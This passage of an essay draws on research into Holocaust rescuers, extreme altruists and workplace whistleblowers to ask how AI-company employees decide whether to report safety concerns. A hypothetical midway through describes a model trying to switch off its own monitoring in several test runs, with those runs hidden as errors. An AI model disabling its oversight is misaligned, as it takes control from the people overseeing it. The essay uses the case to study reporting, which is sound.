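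When explaining why they helped, 87 percent of rescuers gave reasons that the Oliners classed as fairness or care. The survivors' accounts make it less likely that this was flattering hindsight, since 83 percent of them attributed such reasons to the people who had rescued them. Among the actives, 37 percent said their resistance was based on hatred of the Nazis, while only 17 percent of rescuers mentioned that hatred as even one of their reasons. Many actives had also taken serious risks, so courage alone doesn't explain how they differed from the rescuers.

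The Oliners also found that rescuers had a more internal locus of control, meaning they believed more strongly that events depended on their own actions rather than on luck or fate.

Even with these differences taken together, rescuers and non-rescuers overlapped a good deal. Using extensivity, the Oliners sorted 73.1 percent of people into the correct group and misplaced about a quarter. Rescuers made up 406 of the 532 people in the two groups, so on the full sample, calling everyone a rescuer would be right 76 percent of the time. It would also be wrong about every bystander, which is why a single percentage is a poor summary.

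### The people next door

Midlarsky and colleagues tried to measure personality more carefully. They asked survivors in North America to name rescuers whom nobody had yet honoured or interviewed, and encouraged them to include rescuers they had not liked. The survivors named 115 people. The researchers found 85 of them alive, and the 80 who were well enough all took part.

The 73 bystanders had given no help, even when asked, and most had been next-door neighbours of the rescuers in Europe. A further 43 people had emigrated from the same places between 1935 and 1939, before they could have become either rescuers or bystanders. Everyone in the study lived in the United States or Canada at the time of the study.

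The interviews took place in 1991. To avoid prompting people to present themselves as heroes, the interviewers said they were studying the activities and well-being of older European immigrants, and did not mention the war until the personality tests were over. The table gives the average scores. Its last column shows the gap between rescuers and bystanders in standard deviations, a measure of how much people within a group typically differ. This gap was calculated from the published averages.

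| Trait | Rescuers | Bystanders | Prewar emigrants | Gap, rescuers and bystanders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruistic moral reasoning | 10.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Social responsibility | 34.3 | 25.4 | 27.8 | 2.0 |
| Empathic concern | 32.5 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| Risk taking | 25.4 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Autonomy | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| Internal locus of control | 36.4 | 30.7 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
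| Tolerance | 31.0 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 0.6 |

Social responsibility here means helping because it is right, without expecting to gain. The moral reasoning test presented four dilemmas in which the main character's needs conflicted with someone else's. Raters scored how far people appealed to principles they had internalized.

These differences are very large. If social responsibility scores follow a bell curve, a gap of two standard deviations means the average rescuer scored higher than about 98 percent of bystanders. A statistical model using only the seven traits correctly classified 93 percent of people as rescuers or non-rescuers. It misclassified 12 of the 76 rescuers with complete data, but only one of the 112 non-rescuers.

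The researchers could tell bystanders and emigrants apart by personality only 62 percent of the time. So the bystanders were similar to people who had left the same towns before the war, rather than especially callous, and the rescuers were the unusual group.

Even so, a personality test this accurate would be a poor way to find future rescuers, because they are rare. Suppose one person in 200 would become a rescuer, and we test 200,000 people. At the study's success rates, we would pick out 842 of the 1,000 rescuers, but also about 1,800 of the 199,000 other people. About two thirds of our picks would be mistakes, although some of those people might have helped if the occasion had arisen. A real test would probably do worse, since a statistical model usually performs best on the data used to build it.

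Another reason to be careful with the 93 percent is that people who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the rest. A single underlying dimension accounted for just over half of the variation in the seven scores. Midlarsky and colleagues take this dimension to be an altruistic personality. Since people were mostly describing themselves, it could also partly reflect how favourably they saw themselves, and having once saved a life gives someone good reason to think well of themselves.

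### Did rescuing change the rescuers?

The people in Midlarsky's study were about 72 on average when they took the tests, and nobody had tested them before the war. The Oliners also did their interviews some forty years after the events. They assumed that personality changes little after the early twenties, so an old person's answers would reveal a good deal about what that person was like when young.

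That assumption is weakest for people who have been through something extreme. Eva Fogelman, a psychologist who interviewed 300 rescuers, argues in *The Rescuer Self* that successful rescuers "became, in effect, different people". They learned to lie to officials, to steal, and to buy food for seven people without attracting attention, and they kept this up for years. Midlarsky and colleagues accept that rescuing may have changed the personalities of the rescuers they studied, and that their study could not have detected such a change.

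This problem is worst for locus of control. A person who hides a family for two years and sees them survive has learned that their own actions make a difference. Rescuers who might have learned the opposite are largely missing from the studies, so it is unsafe to conclude that people rescued Jews because they already believed unusually strongly in their own effectiveness.

Childhood memories are about a time before the rescue, but they can change too. Someone who has come to value compassion may remember a parent as more compassionate than the parent really was. Einolf similarly worries that rescuers may have adopted extensivity after the rescue, to explain what they had done for other reasons.

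Einolf therefore tested the idea on people with no such history, using a survey of American adults from 1995 and 2005. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how obliged they would feel to help in situations involving their families or more distant people. Those who felt obliged to both groups, rather than only to people close to them, were more likely to volunteer and give to charity. This is good evidence that extensivity is a real difference between people, and not only a story that rescuers told afterwards. But volunteering is far less dangerous than hiding a fugitive, and Einolf points out that helping strangers may itself widen a person's sense of obligation.

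### Living altruists

More recent studies have looked at people who took large risks or made large sacrifices for others in peacetime. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 347 of them with 207 ordinary adults. The altruists included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 53 humanitarian aid workers and 27 people awarded a Carnegie medal for risking their lives to save someone. The rest had donated bone marrow, part of a liver, or a kidney to a person they chose.

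They stood out most consistently for their honesty-humility, roughly an unwillingness to exploit others for personal gain. Five of the six groups scored higher on it than the ordinary adults. The exception was the liver donors, a group of only twelve. Four groups were also less prone to personal distress, the tendency to become absorbed in one's own discomfort during an emergency.

The researchers then gave 275 of the participants a task that comes close to measuring extensivity. They asked each person to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend or relative at number 1 to a bare acquaintance at number 100. The person then chose between keeping sums of money and giving them up for someone at a particular place on the list. The amount people will give up usually falls as the other person becomes more distant, following the formula

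*v* = *V* ÷ (1 + *kN*)

where *N* is the person's place on the list, *V* is the starting amount and *k* is how steeply generosity falls. Psychologists call this fall social discounting. Take two invented people who both start at $80, one with a *k* of 0.05 and the other with a *k* of 0.01. For their closest friend they would give up $76 and $79, which is almost the same. For person number 100 they would give up $13 and $40.

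The liver donors, the aid workers and both kinds of kidney donor all discounted less steeply than ordinary adults. The medal holders, who are the most like Holocaust rescuers, did not clearly differ from ordinary adults, but there were so few medal holders that this is weak evidence either way.

*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022), a smaller study, had similar results. It compared 61 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 58 similar people who had not. The donors agreed more with impartial beneficence, the idea that we should promote everyone's welfare equally. They were no more willing to harm some people to benefit others, and the two groups did not differ in their basic values.

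The newer research conflicts with Midlarsky's results on risk taking and empathy. Midlarsky's rescuers scored far higher than their neighbours on both, but Abigail Marsh, the senior researcher on the 2023 study, says in Medical Xpress' *Psychologists map the psyche of extreme altruists* (2023) that altruists "are not insensitive to risk in general" and do not report more empathy than other people. Perhaps sheltering someone for years takes qualities that donating a kidney does not. But when Marsh's team asked members of the public to guess what altruists are like, people expected them to be better in almost every way, which is also how Midlarsky's rescuers described themselves. The most reliable finding is that altruists give unusual weight to people outside their own circle, which the Oliners, Einolf and the Georgetown team all found using different methods.

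### Standing apart from the neighbours

People who hid Jews usually had to ignore their neighbours' opinions, and might have to fear their neighbours too. The sociologist Nechama Tec studied Polish rescuers in *When Light Pierced the Darkness* (1986) and found that they had often stood out already, for example as communists among Catholics or intellectuals among peasants. She explained this as individualism, which let them stand up for their beliefs against the people around them. The psychologist Perry London had earlier suggested that rescuers were socially marginal and so felt more sympathy for other outsiders. The high autonomy scores in Midlarsky's study fit Tec's account well.

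Fogelman's interviews fit Tec's account less well. Of the first 100 rescuers she spoke to, only 29 felt they had been atypical, and the great majority felt they belonged to their communities. Fogelman attributes the disagreement to geography. Her rescuers came from several countries, while Tec studied only one, where antisemitism was strong and a rescuer had to be an exceptional person.

The Oliners also judged that 52 percent of rescuers had acted mainly from a sense of obligation to a group whose rules they accepted. In parts of the Netherlands, for example, members of Christian Reformed churches regarded Jews as God's chosen people and saw helping them as a way of being faithful to the church. Another 37 percent of rescuers had responded to the victims' distress, and only 11 percent had acted on principles they had largely worked out for themselves.

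Fowler objects that the 52 percent includes very different people. Some had thought hard about their church's teaching and made it their own, while others may have been afraid of exclusion. The objection is fair, but both kinds of rescuer could rely on other people's approval. So rescuers had to be independent of the occupier and often of the majority, but many did not have to stand entirely alone. According to Westhues, the Oliners doubted that teaching people to think independently is the best protection against tyranny, and had more faith in teaching them to care for many kinds of people.

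### Rescuers who said they had no choice

Fogelman sorted rescuers by what first moved them to act. Moral rescuers, who acted from a sense of right and wrong, made up 32 percent. Another 28 percent loved particular Jews or the Jewish people, 12 percent were children who helped their parents, and 5 percent were professionals such as doctors and diplomats for whom helping was part of the job. Most of the rest belonged to anti-Nazi networks and began rescuing Jews through their resistance work. Given this variety, we should be wary of looking for a single type of person. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of children who become vegetarian on their own, points out that living altruists also explain themselves in many ways, from religious faith to explicit utilitarianism.

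Fogelman describes the path from bystander to rescuer in five stages, which she takes from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. A person notices that something is wrong, sees that someone needs help, takes responsibility for helping, chooses a way to help and then carries it out. She considers taking responsibility the most important stage. People rarely went through all five by themselves. A request from someone in need often started the process, as *The importance of being asked* confirms. Rescuers usually committed themselves gradually. Someone might begin by smuggling food into a ghetto, then help one person escape, and end up sheltering that person for years.

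Rescuers seldom reported carefully weighing the pros and cons. Maria N., who sheltered 30 Jews in her home in Poland, told Midlarsky's team that she was always afraid, but that "there was no choice but to do the only decent thing".

The political scientist Kristen Monroe heard the same from many of the rescuers she interviewed, and made it central to her explanation. According to Einolf, she considered and rejected several existing theories of altruism, and concluded that altruists share "a view of the world in which all people are one". Someone who sees the world this way would hardly consider turning away a stranger at the door, just as most parents never consider not feeding their child.

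If rescuers literally saw only one possible course of action, they had no options to weigh. Any theory in which people weigh the odds, such as Near and Miceli's model of whistleblowing, would then have trouble explaining why they acted.

A defender of such theories could answer that "no choice" means that refusing would have been unbearable. Fogelman says that rescuers asked themselves, "Can I live with myself if I say no?" We can count the distress of refusing as a reason to help. Unlike the benefit of helping, this distress doesn't depend on whether the help works, so it could outweigh strong reasons not to help even when success is unlikely. But we could then explain any act by supposing that the person would have felt terrible otherwise. To avoid this, we need to measure how much people care about strangers separately from the act we want to explain, as the social discounting task does.

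There is also evidence that rescuers considered their chances of success. Fogelman writes that they were "neither fools nor suicidal", and offered help only if they thought it had a good chance of working. She also says they judged this quickly. Perhaps they asked whether they could do anything and, if they could, did not go on to weigh the danger against the benefit. If so, somewhat better or worse odds would change few people's decisions, but believing that nothing could be done would stop almost anyone. That fits the Oliners' account of bystanders, who hated the Nazis as the rescuers did but were often paralysed by fear, uncertainty and hopelessness.

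What rescuers counted as success also matters. Marc Donadille, a French pastor and underground leader, recalled that he and his colleagues pushed their knowledge of the gassings to the back of their minds. "What haunted us was to save the Jews that were there," he said. Hiding a family had a reasonable chance of saving them, even though it could not end the Holocaust.

All of this evidence comes from what rescuers remembered decades later, and those who hesitated before helping may have forgotten hesitating. Fogelman called for more research on people who were asked for help and refused. Such research would be a good test of Monroe's explanation, because if those people also felt that they had no choice, that feeling cannot be what set the rescuers apart.

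## How circumstances turned some people into rescuers, and how far the comparison reaches

*Resolute heroes* (2005) opens with the story of Jean Kowalyk, a seamstress in a Ukrainian village where the Germans had set up a work camp. She saw the prisoners treated cruelly day after day and, because of her faith, believed it was wrong. Then a Jewish doctor whom her family knew knocked at her door, fell to his knees and begged for help. She already cared about the prisoners, but his request gave her a way to act on that concern. She hid him and several others behind a false wall until the end of the war.

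Varese and Yaish, in *Altruism*, went back to the Oliners' interviews to see whether requests for help made a difference in general. They argue that a willing person faced two problems. They didn't know how to begin, and they didn't know whether a request was genuine, when helping the wrong person could be very dangerous. A direct request solved the first problem. Rescuers solved the second by helping people they already knew or people sent by a trusted go-between.

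The published paper, *The importance of being asked*, reports that a direct request made people substantially more likely to help, and that few people who were asked refused. Similarly, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman told Blake, in *He once rebuked billionaires for not paying enough taxes*, that people said yes in 96 percent of cases when someone asked them to join the resistance. Bregman concludes that people become good by doing good things, rather than doing them because they are good.

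The share of people in the Oliners' two groups who agreed when asked to help can greatly overstate the share in the population, because rescuers make up about three quarters of the two groups but were a tiny fraction of the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 406 rescuers and 8 of the 126 non-rescuers had been asked to help. Then 96 percent of those asked agreed. At the same rates, in a population of 200,000 that includes 1,000 rescuers, about 490 rescuers and 12,600 other people would have been asked, and fewer than 4 percent of them would have agreed. The difference between the groups doesn't depend on their relative sizes, so it would still hold that 49 percent of rescuers and only 6 percent of the others were asked. But even that difference may be too large, because people who turned a family away have a strong reason to forget being asked.

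Varese and Yaish also acknowledge a selection problem. They think rescuers signalled that they were willing to help, and that people in need then approached them. If so, rescuers were asked partly because of the character others had already seen in them.

Looking at later requests could separate the two explanations. Paulsson (1998), in *The Rescue of Jews by Non-Jews in Nazi-Occupied Poland*, describes how fugitives in Warsaw moved from one hiding place to the next, and how their links to their helpers grew weaker each time. The first helper might be an old friend, and a later one a cousin's brother-in-law or a stranger. Refusals should have stayed rare even among strangers if being asked was what mattered, but they should have become much more common if selection explains the result.

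### Space, papers and people to trust

Someone who agreed to help a fugitive then had to keep that person alive, which required false papers, ration cards, food, shelter and transport, according to the political science site Good Authority. Paulsson estimates that the average Jew hiding in Warsaw went through seven hiding places and three or four sets of documents, and met blackmailers two or three times. Most cases involved payments. By 1944, Jewish and Polish organisations were giving financial help to about 8,500 people, roughly half of the Jews then hiding in the city.

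Some people created their own means and opportunities. Feliks Cywinski and Jan Bochenski sold family land to pay for renting flats, and helped to rescue 26 Jews. A couple named Broniak, who lived near the railway line to Treblinka, built a shelter in their flat although they knew no Jews. Mr Broniak then went to a station where a Jewish work gang was working, befriended one of the men and invited him to hide in the shelter, and the man survived. But Paulsson says such cases were rare, and that Jews nearly always made the first move.

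The timing of organised help also mattered. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) summarises a comparison with Belgium. About 25,000 Jews went into hiding in each country, which was 38 percent of Jews in Belgium but only 18 percent in the Netherlands. Jews in Belgium could build on existing organisations, and many were in hiding by the autumn of 1942. Dutch resistance organisations began to form around May 1943, when most of the Dutch Jews killed in the Holocaust were already dead.

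The strongest evidence for the importance of networks comes from a comparison of churches. Braun, in *Protectors of Pluralism*, begins with Almelo and Borne, two Dutch textile towns about five kilometres apart. In Almelo, two Catholic chaplains hid Jews in their church and then placed them with parishioners, and 42 percent of the town's Jews survived. No successful Catholic network emerged in Borne, where Braun says only 22 percent escaped deportation. (Croes puts survival in Borne at 33.7 percent, which would shrink the gap from 20 points to 9, although his method slightly overstates survival.)

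Both towns' Catholics belonged to the same diocese, but they were a minority in Almelo and a majority in Borne. Braun thinks minority status explains the difference between the towns, for two reasons. Members of a local minority know and depend on one another, so they can build a secret network with less risk of betrayal. Their leaders also find it easier to sympathise with another threatened group, because their own group's survival depends on tolerance.

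Braun tested this in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (2016), using the addresses of 93 percent of Dutch Jews. In Protestant regions, Jews who lived near a Catholic church were more likely to evade deportation (by more than 20 percent, according to Good Authority). In Catholic regions, living near a Protestant church had a similar effect. Neither church's doctrine can explain that pattern. Braun also compared Jews within the same municipality, so that differences in tolerance between towns would not distort the result.

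Braun's critics accept the pattern more readily than the explanation. Tammes (2020), in a review of *Protectors of Pluralism*, points out that Amsterdam, home to more than half of Dutch Jews, had no religious majority. Tammes also objects that living near a minority church doesn't show who did the rescuing, and that Braun left out local factors such as the date when deportations began and the share of policemen who collaborated. Carter-Chand (2021), in *Review of Robert Braun, Protectors of Pluralism*, adds that isolation mattered as well as minority status. One chaplain in a mostly Catholic part of Belgium rescued Jews by using remote farms. In Germany, most Christian minorities responded to their own insecurity by siding with the Nazi state, so insecurity evidently doesn't always lead a group to rescue others.

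### Five steps from noticing to acting

A kind person with a spare room may still do nothing. Latané and Darley's five steps toward helping someone, which Fogelman applied to rescuers, help show where the process breaks down, because failure at any one step is enough to prevent help.

People in a hurry may miss the event. If it is ambiguous, they look at others to see whether anyone is alarmed, and a group of people hiding their worry can convince one another that all is well. Darley and Latané's best-known experiment, from 1968, tested the third step, taking responsibility. Students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Most of those who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with fewer than a third of those who thought four others could hear, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Altruism*. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in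 the Presence of Bystanders?* gives two possible reasons: bystanders may expect someone else to help, and they can share the blame if nobody does.

A victim may still be more likely to get help in a crowd. In another experiment, researchers dropped coins or pencils in lifts. Passengers helped 40 percent of the time when alone with the researcher and 20 percent when five other passengers were present. If six passengers each had an independent 20 percent chance of helping, somebody would help 74 percent of the time. *New Study Suggests Bystander Apathy Is Not the Norm* (2019) similarly reports that bystanders intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts recorded by security cameras in several countries.

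In a hypothetical case at an AI company, a model has officially passed a test of whether it tries to switch off its own monitoring. A researcher opens the logs and sees that it did try in 6 of 300 runs, but somebody had excluded those runs as errors.

1. She notices this only because she read the logs. The summary for managers gives a single score, and she has deadlines of her own.
2. She must decide whether the failures are real, since a bug in the test could produce the same output. Three colleagues have seen the runs and seem calm, but they may be taking comfort from her calm too.
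3. She must treat it as her business. Another team owns the test and a manager has access to the logs, so all four researchers can assume that someone else will raise it.
4. She must know what to do. She could rerun the test, write to whoever approves the release, or use a hotline, but she may not know who would understand the problem or what her confidentiality agreement allows.
5. She must go through with it two days before the launch, knowing that a false alarm would annoy everyone she works with.

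If she had an 80 percent chance of getting through each step, she would reach the end only a third of the time. But if the company required her, by name, to say whether she accepted the excluded runs, that one question would get her through most of the first three steps, much as the knock at the door did for Kowalyk.

Latané and Darley's model fits the lab employee's case imperfectly. They had sudden emergencies in mind, as *Personal Traits of the People Who Help* explains, but she may have weeks to decide. She can use that time to check the evidence or to find reasons not to act.

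### What a combined answer predicts

In her introduction to the collection by Oliner and colleagues, Pearl Oliner notes that people often behave altruistically in one context and selfishly in another. Character alone can't easily explain this. Circumstances probably aren't the full explanation either, since nobody asked the Broniaks to help.

A combined theory predicts more specifically that a request should have its largest effect on people who already care about strangers. The invented figures below illustrate this pattern among people who have the means to help.

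| Share who help | Nobody asks | Someone asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little concern for strangers | 1% | 5% |
| Strong concern for strangers | 5% | 60% |

If only character mattered, the two columns would be the same. If only circumstances mattered, the two rows would be.

The rescuer studies don't provide reliable data for this table, because researchers measured character decades after the rescues and nobody assigned requests for help at random. A study at an AI company could avoid both problems. Independent researchers could give the social discounting task to new employees who consent. Before each model release, the researchers would pick some of these employees at random and ask each one directly whether anything in the test results worried them. The rest would get the usual notice that a reporting channel exists. After a year, the researchers would count the concerns from each group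 and check how many were sound. The combined theory predicts that the direct question would make the most difference among people whose generosity falls least with social distance.

*Helping and Prosocial Behavior*, published by Noba, notes that people often overestimate their willingness to help in hypothetical cases, so a survey asking employees what they would do could not replace the experiment. But the experiment would mostly measure small objections, and resigning in protest might depend on other factors.

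### Where rescuers and AI employees differ

The comparison is about how people decide to take a personal risk for others. It does not equate AI companies with the Nazis or their collaborators, and the two situations differ enough to rule out several tempting conclusions.

The most obvious difference between rescuers and AI employees is what they stood to lose. Józef and Wiktoria Ulma, Polish farmers with six young children, took in a Jewish family and two Jewish sisters. *Those Who Dared to Rescue* (Echoes & Reflections, 2017) recounts how German police found them in March 1944 and shot both parents, all the children and the Jews they had sheltered. An AI employee risks money, a career and perhaps some friendships. The research on physical courage therefore has little bearing on AI companies. The finding about concern for people outside one's own circle applies better, because researchers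 also saw the same concern in kidney donors and ordinary volunteers, who risked far less than the Ulmas.

An employee who stays for the money can also justify it by planning to give the equity to a good cause, whereas a villager who turned a family away to stay safe could hardly claim that this would help more Jews later.

The finding about requests is the hardest to apply to AI lab employees. Fogelman says rescuers knew that Jews would die if they turned down a request. The people a future AI system might kill can't come to a researcher for help in the same way. A colleague can ask for a signature, or a legislator can ask for testimony, and such a request can still show a willing person what to do and assure them that the people involved can be trusted. But refusing doesn't condemn anyone in particular, so the request probably has a weaker effect than a plea from a person in danger.

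Concern for strangers may not extend that far either. The social discounting task stops at the hundredth-closest person in someone's life, who is still an acquaintance, and generosity towards an acquaintance may be weak evidence of concern for billions of people. But an employee who fears human extinction is also afraid for their own children, whereas the rescuers in these studies were not Jewish and would mostly have been safer if they had done nothing.

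People under occupation rarely had to wonder whether the persecution was real or wrong, whereas AI researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is and whether their own company makes things better or worse. Many who stay silent may have reached a different conclusion, so it would be a mistake to treat them like the bystanders of the 1940s. An AI employee can easily get stuck at the second of the five steps, interpreting the event, which is where rescuer research is least helpful.

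Employees of a lawful company can also argue openly. Braun's theory applies to rescue that is both collective and secret, so it has little to do with an objection in a meeting. It is more relevant to employees who are quietly preparing a joint statement and need to trust one another until it is released. The German churches are also a warning, since a small safety team that depends on management for its budget might become more loyal to management.

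Wartime rescuers were more likely to succeed than their popular image suggests, which makes their situation less like that of AI lab employees. Paulsson calculates that about 62 percent of Jews who fled into hiding in Warsaw would have survived if not for a German trap in 1943 and the uprising of 1944, and that about 56 percent did survive in the Netherlands. At the Warsaw rate, someone who used seven equally dangerous hiding places would have had about a 93 percent chance of surviving each one. Rescuers took terrible risks, but their help usually worked, so they are poor evidence that people will make sacrifices when success is unlikely.

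A warning about the AI race is very different, because one company changing course would not be enough to stop it. The finding that still applies is that people act when they see a part of the problem they can do something about. The researcher with the excluded runs, for example, might be able to get the test repeated. The finding gives much less reason to expect her to resign in the hope of stopping the race.

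The last difference is that the rescuers in these studies had mostly played no part in the persecution, while an AI researcher helps to build the system they fear. Under Michael Davis's theory of whistleblowing, this involvement strengthens the duty to speak if the work is seriously wrong. It may also make speaking harder, because the researcher has to admit that years of their work may have been a mistake. We cannot learn much about this from studies that compare rescuers with their neighbours, since neither group had to make such an admission.

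The closest evidence comes from people on the persecuting side. Paulsson points out that Oskar Schindler, as a German and a Nazi Party member, had privileges that Polish rescuers lacked. Paulsson also describes a man who was trying to get his daughter and his fiancée out of the Warsaw ghetto. He approached two German soldiers and asked them to "save three souls". The soldiers looked around and saw no officers, and one of them waved the family through and told them to be quick. This is only an anecdote, but a direct request and the absence of a superior seem to have mattered even with German soldiers.

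## Who reports wrongdoing at work, and why most witnesses stay silent

Unlike most Holocaust rescuers, whistleblowers have belonged to the organisations they defy, and their colleagues have often seen the same evidence and kept quiet. Research on whistleblowing is therefore closer to the position of an AI insider. We can also use it to compare what people say they would do with what they did when they had the chance.

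### Intentions and actions

In a 2012 experiment, the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange had people meet a researcher who seemed to be acting unethically, and gave them a way to inform the local ethics committee. Only 9.4 percent did so, according to *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019). When people are only asked what they would do, more of them say they would report the researcher.

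In workplace surveys, more witnesses report wrongdoing than that, but they are usually still a minority. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) cites a survey at a military base in which 26 percent of people who had seen wrongdoing reported it, and an Australian public-sector survey in which 39 percent did. Dungan and colleagues analysed a 2010 survey of US federal employees, 3,770 of whom had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. About 47 percent of them had told someone with the authority to act, 35 percent had told nobody, and most of the rest had told only people such as relatives, friends or co-workers.

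The federal figure is high partly because it includes people who simply told their supervisor. Of the 1,764 people who reported, 359 used an external channel such as a law enforcement official, a union representative or a journalist. Of those 359, 87 did not also report internally, which is about 5 percent of everyone who reported.

Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, surveyed 1,416 company employees in China, Germany and Russia to compare intentions with actions. Those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at work said whether they had reported it. The rest imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 to 5. Oelrich scored an actual report as 5 and silence as 1. People with a real case averaged 2.70, which means about 42 percent had reported it, while people imagining one averaged 3.35. The two groups were different people but were similar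 in age, gender and rank.

Much whistleblowing research asks people about imagined cases, so it matters whether the same things influence intentions and actions. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to what people intended than to what they did. Oelrich points out that the samples came from studies with very different designs, and that several variables lacked data on both intentions and actions. Still, it would be unwise to treat a survey of what AI employees say they would do as a forecast of what they will do.

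### Evidence, rank and personality

In the research that Fischer and colleagues review, people are more likely to report wrongdoing when it is more serious, when reporting it could earn them money, and when the people around them approve of whistleblowing. In the federal survey, witnesses who worried that they lacked proof, or that the problem might not be serious enough, were less likely to have reported it. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, drew on a 2012 study by Marcia Miceli, Janet Near and colleagues to suggest that organisations teach employees what counts as sufficient evidence and give them a stronger sense of leverage.

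AI insiders who worry mainly about where the race between companies will lead are at a disadvantage in this respect, because no document can prove where it will lead.

There is only weak evidence that senior people report more, even though they have more influence and know the organisation better. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that employees with longer service were more likely to report, but Oelrich found no effect of rank or length of service on either intentions or actions. Older employees in Oelrich's survey were somewhat more willing to report in an imagined case, but no more likely to have reported a real one. In the federal survey, adding years of service, education and supervisory status did not significantly improve the predictions.

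Personality results are even less consistent. Fischer and colleagues collected correlations between personality traits and whistleblowing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Honesty-humility, the trait that stood out among living altruists, had a correlation of 0.30 with whistleblowing in an economic game, but only 0.02 in Bocchiaro's experiment. Extraversion had a correlation of 0.26 when people recalled their own past conduct and 0.09 in Bocchiaro's experiment. Bocchiaro's whistleblowers tended to be less emotional and more open to experience, but neither difference was statistically significant.

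Even the correlation of 0.30 is modest. For two groups of equal size, it corresponds to an average gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, while Midlarsky's rescuers differed from bystanders by 2.0 standard deviations on social responsibility. Whistleblowers may be more ordinary than rescuers, but Midlarsky's gap may also be larger because the subjects took their tests decades after the rescues.

Fischer and colleagues think the results are mixed because researchers have tested traits without much theory about when each one should matter. They divide the decision into four phases: noticing and interpreting the wrongdoing, taking personal responsibility, choosing a response, and weighing its benefits and drawbacks. These phases resemble Latané and Darley's steps towards helping, except that people can go through them in any order and return to earlier ones. A trait that helps in one phase might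 have no effect in another. An economic game mostly tests how people weigh benefits and drawbacks, because players can hardly miss the wrongdoing, so the people who act in a game may differ from those who act in a real office.

### Fairness against loyalty

Reporting a colleague can be fair and disloyal at the same time. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argue that many decisions about whistleblowing depend on whether a person puts fairness or loyalty first. They define fairness as treating all people and groups equally, and loyalty as favouring one's own group.

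They began by asking 83 people how they ranked the two values and how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who valued fairness over loyalty were somewhat more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28. Everyone was less willing to report friends and relatives than strangers. (The 2005 meta-analysis had found the opposite for intentions, with people more willing to report someone close to them, so this point is unsettled.)

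To test whether these values cause reporting rather than only correlate with it, Waytz and colleagues ran two experiments, with 293 people in total, that tried to change which value was on people's minds. Half the participants wrote about why it is more important to be just than loyal, and half wrote the reverse. Those who argued for justice were more willing to report, by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.4 in the other. Most of the difference came from offences by friends and family, and the essay made no clear difference for offences by strangers.

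Another 135 people described a real occasion when they had or had not reported someone they knew. Independent readers found that 72 percent of those who had reported cited fairness as a reason, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. They found that 23 percent of those who had reported cited loyalty, compared with 49 percent of those who had not. People may, however, choose the more respectable value when they explain themselves afterwards.

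In the last experiment, 157 online workers wrote an essay on fairness or loyalty among fellow workers. They then saw careless work that another worker had apparently done, and said whether the researchers should bar that person from future studies. The fairness group averaged 4.36 out of 7 for reporting, and the loyalty group 3.72. As far as the participants knew, the decision was real, but they risked nothing by reporting and the culprit was a stranger.

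More recent experiments make the effect look less dependable. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025), in *Conflicting Loyalties*, used similar essays in two experiments, with 393 and 192 people, and found no significant overall difference in either. They argue that loyalty can also be a reason to speak. In 2020, Sophie Zhang leaked a memo alleging that Facebook, which had recently fired her, had let politicians misuse its platform. She said she was caught "between my loyalties to the company and my loyalties to the world".

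On this view, the effect of loyalty depends on which group a person has in mind. Colleagues are concrete and nearby, while humanity is abstract, so people who think more abstractly should find it easier to be loyal to humanity. People tend to think more abstractly about distant events, so in the second experiment participants learned that another worker had broken the rules either 24 hours or 12 months earlier. Those who had written about loyalty scored 5.09 out of 7 for reporting the old offence and 4.44 for the recent one. Those who had written about fairness scored higher for reporting the recent offence, which the researchers had not predicted.

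In a third study, of 355 people, van Houwelingen and colleagues tested whether loyalty to humanity explains the effect. They report that it does among people who value loyalty highly. Across the whole sample, though, identifying with all humanity correlated at only 0.06 with approving of whistleblowing, so the explanation is still tentative. An AI company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity would be an interesting place to test it, because an employee there could see either speaking or staying silent as loyalty to humanity.

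### The test on federal employees

The federal survey is a tougher test, because its respondents had seen real wrongdoing in their own agencies. Dungan and colleagues grouped many of the survey questions into 14 scores and used all 14 together to predict who had reported the wrongdoing. They left out people who had told only friends or co-workers. Of the remaining 3,076 witnesses, 57 percent had reported it.

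The table shows how the odds of reporting change when a given score rises by one point on a four- or five-point scale. The last column, calculated from those odds, shows how the 57 percent would change.

| One-point rise in | Odds multiplied by | Share who report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern for people beyond one's own group | 1.32 | 64% |
| Understanding of the bodies that handle reports | 1.16 | 61% |
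| Belief that the organisation is fair | 1.13 | 60% |
| Fear of reprisal | 1.00 | 57% |
| Concern about loyalty | 0.88 | 54% |
| Importance placed on protection and anonymity | 0.85 | 53% |
| Doubts about seriousness or proof | 0.83 | 53% |

Concern for others was the strongest predictor, which fits the evidence about extensivity in rescuers. But no single score made a very large difference, and many people with strong concern for others must have stayed silent.

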